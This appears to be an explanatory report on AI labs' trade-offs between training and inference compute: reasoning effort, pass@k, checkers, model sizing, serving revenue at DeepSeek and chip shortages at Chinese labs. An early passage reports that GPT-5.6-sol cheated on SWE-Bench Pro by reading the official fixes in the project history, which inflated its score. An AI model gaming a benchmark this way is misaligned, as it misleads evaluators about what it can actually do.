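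Models sometimes solved fewer tasks with more reasoning effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from its second-highest effort setting to its highest, it solved five of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at the lower setting, but failed eight that it had solved. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and in a repeated test on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The extra effort therefore seems more likely to have failed to help than to have done harm.

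Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from cheating. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A lab that measures its own gains from longer reasoning has to prevent this kind of cheating first, or it will overestimate the gains.

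### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, making ten times as many attempts raises the chance of at least one success nearly tenfold, as long as the number of attempts, k, is much smaller than 1/p. The returns fall quickly once k approaches 1/p.

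The formula applies to a single problem, so it gives too high a result if p is a benchmark's average success rate. Suppose a model solves half the problems on 50% of attempts and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 25%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 94% of the problems within ten attempts, but the true figure is just under 50%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error is always an overestimate. A lab should calculate pass@k for each problem and then take the average.

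A bigger problem is that somebody has to find the correct answer among the k attempts. Pass@k describes what the user gets if the lab can run tests on a program or pass a proof to a proof checker. If nobody can tell which answers are correct, a user who picks one at random is right with probability p, the same as with a single attempt.

The lab can use majority voting, which picks the most common answer across attempts, but this only helps if the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 75% with 11 votes and 98% with 101. A model that is right 40% of the time drops to 25% and then 2%, although its pass@11 is 99.6%. When wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, voting can succeed with p well below 50%. More votes add little once one answer is clearly ahead.

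An unreliable checker also limits the gain. Suppose a model is right on 5% of attempts, and its checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 50 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 51% of the time. Generating 10,000 attempts would not change that percentage. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, it would rise to 98%, so the lab might do better to use its chips to improve the checker than to generate more attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, similarly concludes that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the model that scores the answers is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

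With a good checker, a lab can also avoid paying for high effort where low effort is enough. Sun and colleagues started every task at the lowest setting and retried at the highest only after a failed check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest setting. Across the eight models, the median saving over always using the highest setting was 25% on AIME and 41% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Part of the improvement in success comes from having a second attempt. On AIME and GPQA, the check amounts to consulting the answer key, which a lab doesn't have for its users' questions. When the models picked a setting themselves from the task description, they did not consistently beat a random choice.

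### Teams of agents

DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash to work in teams. A lead agent creates teammates, gives each a part of the task, then reviews and tests their combined work. The RL reward included a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for the length of the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another.

On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, teams of agents nearly completed 13.6% within one hour, about the same as a single agent's 12.8%. With eight hours, teams nearly completed 30.0% and single agents 20.4%. On FrontierSWE v2, which has larger tasks, teams scored 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents scored 28.2%.

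These comparisons give teams and single agents equal time, but a team can generate many more tokens per hour. They show that teams finish more work before a deadline, which is valuable to an impatient user, but they don't show that teams make better use of chips. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary, and it compared the best team configurations it had observed with the best single-agent ones. The ProgramBench score peaked at eight hours in a twelve-hour test, so the teams had stopped gaining from extra time by then. In general, a team can help only as far as the work divides into parts, and its members use some of their tokens on messages to each other.

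### Choosing the size of the next model

The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter ignores the cost of using the model. Roberts and colleagues worked out what a lab should train if it plans to have the model attempt every problem several times. Their Train-to-Test laws set two budgets, one for training and one for inference:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

The second counts the operations for one token in each of k attempts. A fixed inference budget therefore allows k = C_inf ÷ 2N attempts, and a model half the size gets twice as many. They extended the Chinchilla formula with a term for the attempts,

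L = E + a ÷ Nᵅ + b ÷ Dᵝ + g ÷ kᵞ,

and also built a second version that predicts pass@k directly and allows for differences in difficulty between problems.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They used eight simple tasks, four of them existing benchmarks and four synthetic. Under both versions, the optimal model is much smaller than under Chinchilla and is trained on far more text. To test this, the researchers trained 21 more models well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. The table compares the best of these with the best conventional models on some of the tasks. All the models compared had the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same inference budget.

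| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

The overtrained models performed best on all eight tasks. The inference budget allowed 27 attempts for the 37-million-parameter model and one for the 901-million-parameter model. At this training budget, the smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tested it, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters became somewhat less extreme. This is consistent with earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

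These results are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in a frontier model. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, some of the scores are close to zero, and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest run in the study. None of the models went through RL or wrote long reasoning chains. The results also use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the small model's 27 attempts is correct. Without a checker to identify the correct attempt, the small model would lose much of its advantage.

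The direction is still useful for a lab planning its next pretraining run. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the same compute, the lab could train a 35-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion. Using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss would be about 4% higher, about the same increase as from using a quarter less training compute. But generating each token would take half as much compute, so the model could write chains twice as long or make twice as many attempts on the same chips. For a lab that sells mostly long reasoning, the smaller model is the better choice. Shen and colleagues' chess results also support this choice, because the gains from RL depended more on the number of pretraining tokens than on model size.

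The supply of good text limits how much compute a lab can use to pretrain a model of a given size. To use the whole shipment of 100,000 H200s on a 70-billion-parameter model, a lab would have to find about 540 trillion tokens. Otherwise, it has to train a larger model or use the rest of the chips for something else.

### How much inference replaces how much training

The first widely used estimates came from Andy Jones's 2021 study of programs that play the board game Hex and from 2023 work by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises both as showing that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. At that rate, replacing a tenfold increase in pretraining would take 10 to 100 times as much inference.

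Villalobos and Atkinson found that the method heavily affects how far training compute and inference compute can be traded for each other. The table converts their figures, which Epoch AI reproduces, from orders of magnitude into multiples.

| Method | Largest range in training compute | Matching range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
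| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Tree search in game-playing programs | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing weights after training) | about 10 times | about 10 times |

When answers are easy to check, a lab can replace much more of its training compute with inference, but on average it needs 100 times as much inference compute for each tenfold cut in training compute.

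Later evidence from language models falls within the same range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, compares how many tokens different models need to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (MIRI reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts give 1.2.) The ratio in compute is probably smaller. If a tenth of the training compute meant a model about a third the size, as it would under Chinchilla scaling, each token would take about a third as much compute, and the smaller model would need only four or five times the inference compute.

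Tasks differ as much as methods do. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the V4 models without reasoning and at two effort levels. These are V4-Flash's scores on five tests:

| Test | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (contest mathematics) | 40.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 55.2% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
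| SWE Verified (software repair) | 73.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 83.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% |

Reasoning more than doubled scores in contest mathematics but barely changed them on broad knowledge. A model can work out a proof from what it has learned, but longer reasoning can't supply a fact it never learned, so pretraining is the better remedy for missing knowledge. If a model almost never solves a task, replacing pretraining with longer reasoning would take a nearly unlimited amount of compute.

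If a lab knows its exchange rate, it can estimate how to divide compute between training a model and running it. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training replaces ten times the inference, the lab can use 10 on each and get the same results for 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of magnitude of inference, total compute is lowest when training's share is

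α ÷ (α + β).

MIRI's token counts would make that share 54%, and the full range of 10 to 100 times would make it 50% to 67%. OpenAI's 2024 spending on training was far below this share if only final training runs count as training, and above it if all R&D does. The rule assumes that the lab can foresee demand and that the exchange rate holds over the relevant range. In *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, Epoch AI expects the exchange rate to hold for a few orders of magnitude at most.

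### When a one-off cost pays for itself

Suppose a lab could get the same improvement from a $10 million RL programme, about 2,300 H200s for 90 days, or from adding 8,000 tokens to every reasoning chain. On the H200 figures used earlier for generating rollouts, those tokens take 22 chip-seconds and cost about 1.2 cents. The RL programme breaks even after

$10,000,000 ÷ $0.0124 ≈ 800 million answers.

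A lab that gives 10 million answers a day would reach 800 million in 80 days. One that gives 100,000 a day would need 22 years, far longer than any model stays in use. Small labs should therefore favor longer reasoning, and large labs should favor training.

The share of questions that need the extra tokens matters just as much. If the large lab can identify the 1% of questions that benefit and lengthens only those chains, it is back to 100,000 long answers a day, and the RL programme is no longer worthwhile.

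RL may also increase the compute needed for each answer. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL makes new tasks possible largely because the trained model can use longer outputs. If the RL programme in the example also lengthened the average chain by 2,000 tokens, it would save only 6,000 tokens per answer, and the break-even point would rise to about 1.1 billion answers.

Another method increases the computation for each token instead of the number of tokens, by running some of the model's layers more than once. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compared a looped model, which started with 0.8 billion parameters, with an otherwise identical model without looping. After 5 billion tokens of further training, the ordinary model would have needed 18% more tokens to match the looped one, but looping had raised the cost of training by 16% to 25%, depending on how one counts. The improvement nearly offset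 the added training cost. But looping also requires extra computation for every token the lab serves, so it isn't worthwhile for a model with many users.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A result that requires an expensive reasoning chain today may cost much less to produce next year. Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gave an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain's rough estimate is that the cost of reaching a given capability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year.

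The causes he lists include smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning, better inference software and cheaper chips. He also expects limits, because a model below some size is probably too small to be a capable general agent, and models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a larger study, found a faster rate. The lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The rate was 16 to 19 times a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 times for games and puzzles. The decline also slows over time, from a rate of 75 times a year when a score is first reached to 4.7 times a year two years later. Denain's range is therefore fairly close for older capabilities.

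*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for each model's benchmark performance, Zhu found that the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with estimates from 29% to 59% depending on the method. Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track only the cheapest model at each level. A price per token also doesn't reflect the savings when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, but his task data cover too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold figure. The rate of decline can also vary widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

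When Zhu followed the same models over time, their list prices fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the decline in his index came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A lab therefore can't expect its current model on its current chips to become 13 times cheaper to run. It gets most of that saving by training a better successor or adopting someone else's, and training takes chips away from inference.

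Long reasoning, then, often lets a lab offer a new capability sooner. If the cost of that capability falls tenfold a year, a lab that pays for ten times as many tokens can offer it about a year before it would otherwise be affordable. Early access can be worth a lot for research or for a few demanding customers, but the expense is harder to justify for millions of routine questions.

### The crowding effect

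When every chip is busy, longer chains of thought leave less capacity for other users. If the average chain grows from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens and the chips generate the same number of tokens per second, the fleet can answer only one thirtieth as many questions. At 50 tokens per second per user, the wait for a chain to finish also grows from 20 seconds to ten minutes.

The exact ratio depends on the prompt length and the KV cache. If the servers of eight H200s from the earlier example run the same 70-billion-parameter model on 8,000-token prompts, the context averages 8,500 tokens while the model writes a 1,000-token chain and 23,000 while it writes a 30,000-token chain. With the longer chain, the server has room for far fewer users at once, so each chip generates fewer tokens per second.

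| Chain length | Tokens per second per chip | Decode (chip-seconds) | Prefill (chip-seconds) | Answers per second, 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,620 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 84,000 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 50.3 | 0.6 | 2,000 |

All these figures are upper bounds, but their ratio is still useful. With the longer chains, the fleet answers about one forty-third as many questions. A model with a small cache loses less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps 890 bytes per token in the chips' memory for its main cache, compared with about 330,000 in this example, so longer chains would hardly slow its decode. If decode in the example didn't slow down at all, the fleet would answer about one sixteenth as many questions. That drop is smaller than the 30-fold increase in chain length because reading the prompt takes about as long as writing a 1,000-token chain, and that time doesn't grow with the chain.

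If capacity for running agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did last year, a fleet would need more than two years to recover from a 30-fold increase in chain length. It is usually better to reserve long chains for some questions. If only 5% of questions get the 30,000-token chain and the rest stay at 1,000, the average chain is 2.45 times as long, and by a simple token count the fleet can still answer 41% as many questions as before. During quiet hours, longer chains use chips that would otherwise be idle, so a lab can raise the effort setting at night and lower it when the queue grows.

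## Valuing more serving capacity

A lab can also keep its models' effort settings unchanged and use new chips to answer more users. The extra answers bring in revenue that can pay for later chips, and users' requests give the lab training data. Customers who would otherwise have had to wait stay instead of moving to a competitor. Some users are the lab's own researchers, who may build the next model faster with more help from the current one.

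Epoch AI models a lab's output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the compute used for inference, T is the compute used to train the model, and c is about 1, with considerable uncertainty. Doubling the serving chips doubles output. If c is 1, doubling the training compute as well doubles output again, because a better model produces more with each chip. A lab that stops training so it can serve more users therefore gives up growth in revenue per serving chip. The formula assumes stable prices and enough demand, but a single lab can quickly run out of waiting users.

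### DeepSeek's inference account

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published the costs and theoretical revenue of its inference system over 24 hours. It was serving two models at the time, the general-purpose V3 and the reasoning model R1, on nodes of eight Nvidia H800s. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the account, the service occupied 278 nodes at peak and 226.75 on average. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost

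226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 a day.

The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek calculated the theoretical revenue by applying R1's prices to every token. Those prices are listed in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

| Tokens | Amount in 24 hours | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
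|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cached | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Input, not cached | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total, without the rounding, was $562,027. That is about 6.5 times the rent, or a profit of 545% of cost.

DeepSeek also reported that a prefill node handled about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, and a decode node generated about 14,800 output tokens a second. At those rates, the day's input needed about 95 nodes and its output about 131, for a total that matches the reported average almost exactly. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a decode node served about 700 users at once.

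DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", as quoted in Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, because V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and the app were free, and prices were discounted at night. DeepSeek didn't publish the actual figure, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the service's rent. If customers had paid for 40% of the tokens, at half of R1's prices on average, revenue would have been 20% of the theoretical figure, or about $112,000 a day. If they had paid for only 25% at the same average price, revenue would have been about $70,000 a day, and the service would have lost money even before salaries and research.

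Serving can also help pay for later chips. If a serving chip earns the full theoretical revenue, its surplus after rent is enough to rent more than five other chips. If it earns 20% of that revenue, the lab needs the surplus from about three and a half serving chips to rent one for research.

The average node's earnings still overstate what the next one would earn, because demand is high for only part of the day. At 20% of the theoretical revenue, a node brings in about $21 an hour. An extra node that has customers for seven hours a day earns about $145, which covers its rent for those hours ($112) but not for the whole day ($384). It is worth adding only if the lab has other work for it during the other seventeen hours.

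A lab can test whether extra capacity brings in revenue by adding some at an unchanged price and seeing whether paid tokens increase. If only free use increases, the chips add costs but no revenue. Revenue comes in quickly, and DeepSeek's customers pay in advance into an account balance. But turning that revenue into working chips takes months, and is possible only if the lab can find chips to buy or rent.

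### The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the company's autumn 2026 prices for V4-Pro, its large model, and V4-Flash, its smaller one. The table applies these prices to traffic from February 2025. The last column shows the output each node would need to average, counting prefill nodes, to cover its rent of $16 an hour.

| Model and period | Cached input, per million tokens | Other input | Output | Revenue from the 2025 traffic | Output tokens per second per node to cover rent |
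|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1,031,000 | 720 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $516,000 | 1,450 |
| V4-Flash, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $344,000 | 2,170 |
| V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $172,000 | 4,350 |

In February 2025 nodes averaged about 8,600 output tokens a second, so a system that fast would cover its rent in every row. But V4-Pro is a different model, too large to run well on older chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 49 billion active parameters. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that the earlier V3.2 needs.

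AA-AgentPerf, the coding-agent benchmark described earlier, provides a rough check on throughput. An H200 running V4-Pro sustained 1.4 agents, or about 11 per eight-GPU server. If every agent received 50 tokens a second without pause, the server would generate 560 tokens a second, too few to cover its rent at the 2025 mix of input and output. But agents send much more input than chatbot users do. With 100 input tokens for every output token, 95% of them cached, the same server would bring in about $30 an hour at peak prices and $15 off-peak. V4-Pro on H200s would then make money during the day and roughly break even at night.

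This estimate depends on assumed speeds and an assumed mix, but it fits what DeepSeek said when it launched V4 in April. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes a footnote in which the company blamed V4-Pro's limited throughput on constraints on high-end compute. A lab repeating the calculation should use its own measured throughput and that month's prices. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's prices by 75% on 22 May (Zieminski, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, 2026) and then raised them in August. An estimate made in June with the launch prices would have put revenue at four times the correct figure.

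### Moving chips to research at night

DeepSeek ran its inference service on all its nodes during the day and moved some of them to research and training when demand fell at night. The service peaked at 278 nodes and averaged 226.75, a difference of 51.25 nodes, or 9,840 GPU-hours a day. Ten days at that rate would provide about as much GPU time as the whole RL run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while V3's pretraining would have taken about nine months.

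Pretraining is a poor fit for these hours because it needs a fixed group of linked chips for weeks. Generating synthetic data and running small experiments suit these hours better, as do RL rollouts if the lab logs every token as DeepSeek does. The lab still loses some time when it switches, because serving nodes have to finish their current requests and load different software and weights.

A lab can also attract paying customers at night by charging less. DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak prices on 16 August 2026, and DeepSeek (2026) presented the lower rate as a way to make customers' scheduling more flexible. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the week's 168 hours, and all other hours cost half as much. Customers who can wait will move their work to the evening, which shortens the daytime queue but leaves fewer idle chips for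 research.

Serving and research therefore compete for the same hours at night, and the lab should compare them using the off-peak price. In the H200 example, V4-Pro brings in $15 per server-hour off-peak, less than the $16 cost of renting an equivalent server for research. If the lab has useful RL to run, it should serve its existing customers at night but not spend money to attract more. The result may differ for V4-Flash, because the same chips can generate more tokens with a smaller model.

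### Customers and usage data

When a lab turns users away, it can lose their future spending as well as the immediate sale. Suppose a customer brings in $400 a month after serving costs and would normally stay for another 20 months. Losing that customer costs the lab $8,000. If a week of long queues raises the chance of losing them by five percentage points, it costs the lab $400 on average, or a month's profit from that customer.

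The five points are the hardest part to estimate. The lab could compare customers who hit its limits with similar customers who didn't, or vary the limits at random for small groups. Developers who pay by the token can leave within days. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so customers can switch to or from it with few changes to their software. But companies with annual contracts may not leave until renewal, so a lab that looks only at last month's revenue will notice the losses late.

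People often cite DeepSeek's history as a warning. ChinaTalk argues that the company lost talent and its domestic lead because it concentrated on research after R1 instead of building a business that earned revenue. Meanwhile, ByteDance's Doubao became China's most-downloaded chatbot. In April 2026 DeepSeek began looking for outside money, partly to train larger models and keep its staff. But it also had a training run fail in 2025 and spent months moving its software to Huawei chips. More serving capacity might not have kept its users without the consumer products that competitors were building.

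Usage data is harder to value. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models improves them and leads to further adoption. Luong expects data from factories, robots and research to be especially valuable because competitors can't easily collect it. Her paper gives good evidence of adoption but doesn't measure how much the data improves a model.

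Usage data is worth more to a lab that is short of training tasks, as DeepSeek seems to have been before V4.1-Flash. A lab can turn a user's request into an RL task only if it has permission to use the request and can score the answers. It can score a software repair that comes with tests, but it usually can't score advice. To measure the data's value, a lab could train two copies of a model with the same compute, one with tasks drawn from usage and one without, and compare them on recent requests that neither has seen. This would take at least one training cycle, which lasts weeks or months.

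More traffic of the same kind adds few useful tasks. A service that writes 168 billion tokens a day already gets more ordinary questions than it can use, and another 10% would mostly repeat them. A small amount of capacity for a new group of users, such as chip designers, could provide more useful tasks than a large expansion of the existing chatbot.

### Models working for the lab's own researchers

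A lab's researchers use its models to write code, plan experiments and check results, which takes up chips that could otherwise serve customers. The benefit is faster progress on the next model, though the evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed.

The main findings on AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, were that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

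Seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI systems helped researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

The October finding is better evidence on the speed of progress because it rests on a measured trend, whereas "a major factor" is not quantified. Four releases in five weeks show a faster schedule, but the models were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. Google also has a reason to favour this account. The Next Web reports that Sekhon, a DeepMind executive, defended the industry's spending on data centres by pointing to AI that improves itself, while Alphabet, Google's parent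 company, planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. But Kavukcuoglu spoke after the report, and the help may have grown in between.

Both accounts could be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the Argon report showing that the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Because the other 70% is unchanged, development as a whole becomes only 1.37 times as fast. If researchers were already waiting for chips to run their experiments, faster coding would mostly add to the number of experiments waiting.

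AI would help such a lab more by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on one H100. Each run had 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

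The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, the model would need about 17. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the chip time used, doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. AI has therefore recently improved faster at reducing the chip time needed for good results than at improving the results themselves, and the reduction is worth most to a lab that is short of chips.

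Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas and found none in 540 of the models' final submissions, most of which combined or tuned known methods. The human submissions contained none either, so this is little evidence of how models compare with experts. The models were clearly weak at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

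The TasteVal tasks were easier to score than most research at a leading lab. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. If a fifth of a lab's experiments resembled the TasteVal tasks, a 2.3-fold gain on those would cut its total experiment time by 11%. If the gain were half that, or 1.15-fold, the saving would be under 3%.

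The tokens can also cost more than the chip time they save. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average. At most $100 of that was chip time, at $2.50 an hour, so the tokens cost at least $180. Saving 23 hours on a single H100 is worth only $57. For an experiment on 64 chips, the same saving would be worth about $3,600, and the tokens might cost no more than they do for one chip. A lab should therefore give its models' help first to teams that run large experiments. In small experiments, most of the saving is in salaries, since an expert's run cost $9,123.

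A lab could measure its own return by giving randomly chosen research teams a larger token allowance and comparing how much chip time they and the other teams need to reach agreed results. Differences in single experiments would appear within days or weeks. An effect on finished models would take months to appear, and the lab would have to separate it from the effect of having more chips.

### Open weights

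When a lab publishes a model's weights, other firms can serve the model on their own chips. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT License, which permits commercial use. Doubleword, an inference company, offers both V4-Pro and the smaller V4 Flash. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists Doubleword's prices as $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. The output price is less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price. For V4-Pro, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the same input and output prices that DeepSeek charges at peak times.

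DeepSeek keeps an advantage with agents because it charges less for cached input. The agent in the earlier example uses 100 input tokens per output token, and 95% of its input is cached. Running it on V4-Flash costs about $2.40 per million output tokens, including input, at DeepSeek's off-peak rates and $2.50 at Doubleword. Running it on V4-Pro costs $14.70 at DeepSeek's peak rates and $22.90 at Doubleword. Outside firms are therefore more likely to take short or one-off requests than long agent sessions.

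The effect of publishing a model's weights on the lab depends on whether its chips are full. Suppose the lab can serve 100 units of demand and customers want 160. If it keeps the model closed, it sells 100 units, and the customers who want the other 60 wait or use a competitor's model. If it publishes the weights and other firms serve 80 units, it sells the remaining 80. It loses 20 units of revenue but frees a fifth of its serving chips for research, and no customer has to change models.

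Suppose the lab receives enough new chips to serve another 60 units. It can sell all 60 if its model is closed, but if the weights are open it has no unmet demand, so the new chips add no serving revenue unless the lab wins customers back with lower prices or better service. Open weights therefore reduce the marginal value of a serving chip and strengthen the case for using new chips for training. A lab that expects a large shipment could keep its model closed until it has sold the new capacity, then publish the weights.

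The lab also loses the usage data from requests that go to other firms, though in return it can learn from what outsiders publish. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the largest such collection there. The lab can study these models to learn which changes work, but so can its competitors, and the lab doesn't see the private requests and failures that would make the best new training tasks.

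## Finding the binding constraint at a Chinese lab

Chinese labs don't publish their queue lengths or their plans for the next training run, so outsiders have to use side effects to infer whether serving or training is short of chips. These include limits on users, price rises, delayed models and what a lab does with chips it could have sold.

### Signs of a shortage

| Sign | Usual meaning | Other possible causes |
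|---|---|---|
| Paying users hit limits or can't subscribe | Demand exceeds the chips assigned to serving | A rush after a launch, or chips held back for a training run |
| Only free users hit limits | Free use is worth less than other uses of the chips | Pressure on users to pay |
| Token prices rise | Demand exceeds serving capacity | A better model, dearer chips, the end of a discount |
| The next model is late | Too few chips for training | A failed run, a move to new chips, lack of data |
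| Researchers queue for chips or drop RL runs | Too few chips for research | Poor scheduling |
| Chips resell for more than they cost | Chips are scarce for every use | Speculation, expected export rules |
| The lab rents out its own chips | It has more than it can use well | Chips unsuited to its own work, a need for revenue |

No row directly compares the value of a chip in serving with its value in training. A lab that turns customers away would clearly earn something from one more serving chip, but that chip might be worth even more in training. The best evidence is therefore how a lab uses chips that could do either job. A lab that closes sign-ups while it starts a large training run thinks training is worth more, and a lab that interrupts research to serve its subscribers thinks serving is worth more.

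The binding constraint can also change within months. A training run uses chips before a release, and demand from users comes after it, so evidence from launch week is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

### Rationed service in 2026

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Lin said this demand took up the vast majority of "our compute". American labs, he said, had ten to a hundred times as much compute and devoted much of it to next-generation research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) cites the *South China Morning Post* for the remarks.

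Lin's "we" could mean Alibaba or Chinese labs in general. The claim is believable for Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, but it would be too broad for all Chinese labs, since MiniMax and Z.ai had spent most of their 2025 compute budgets on research. It also describes how the average chip is used, not how an additional chip would be used. Lin also ran a research team, and research teams usually want more chips.

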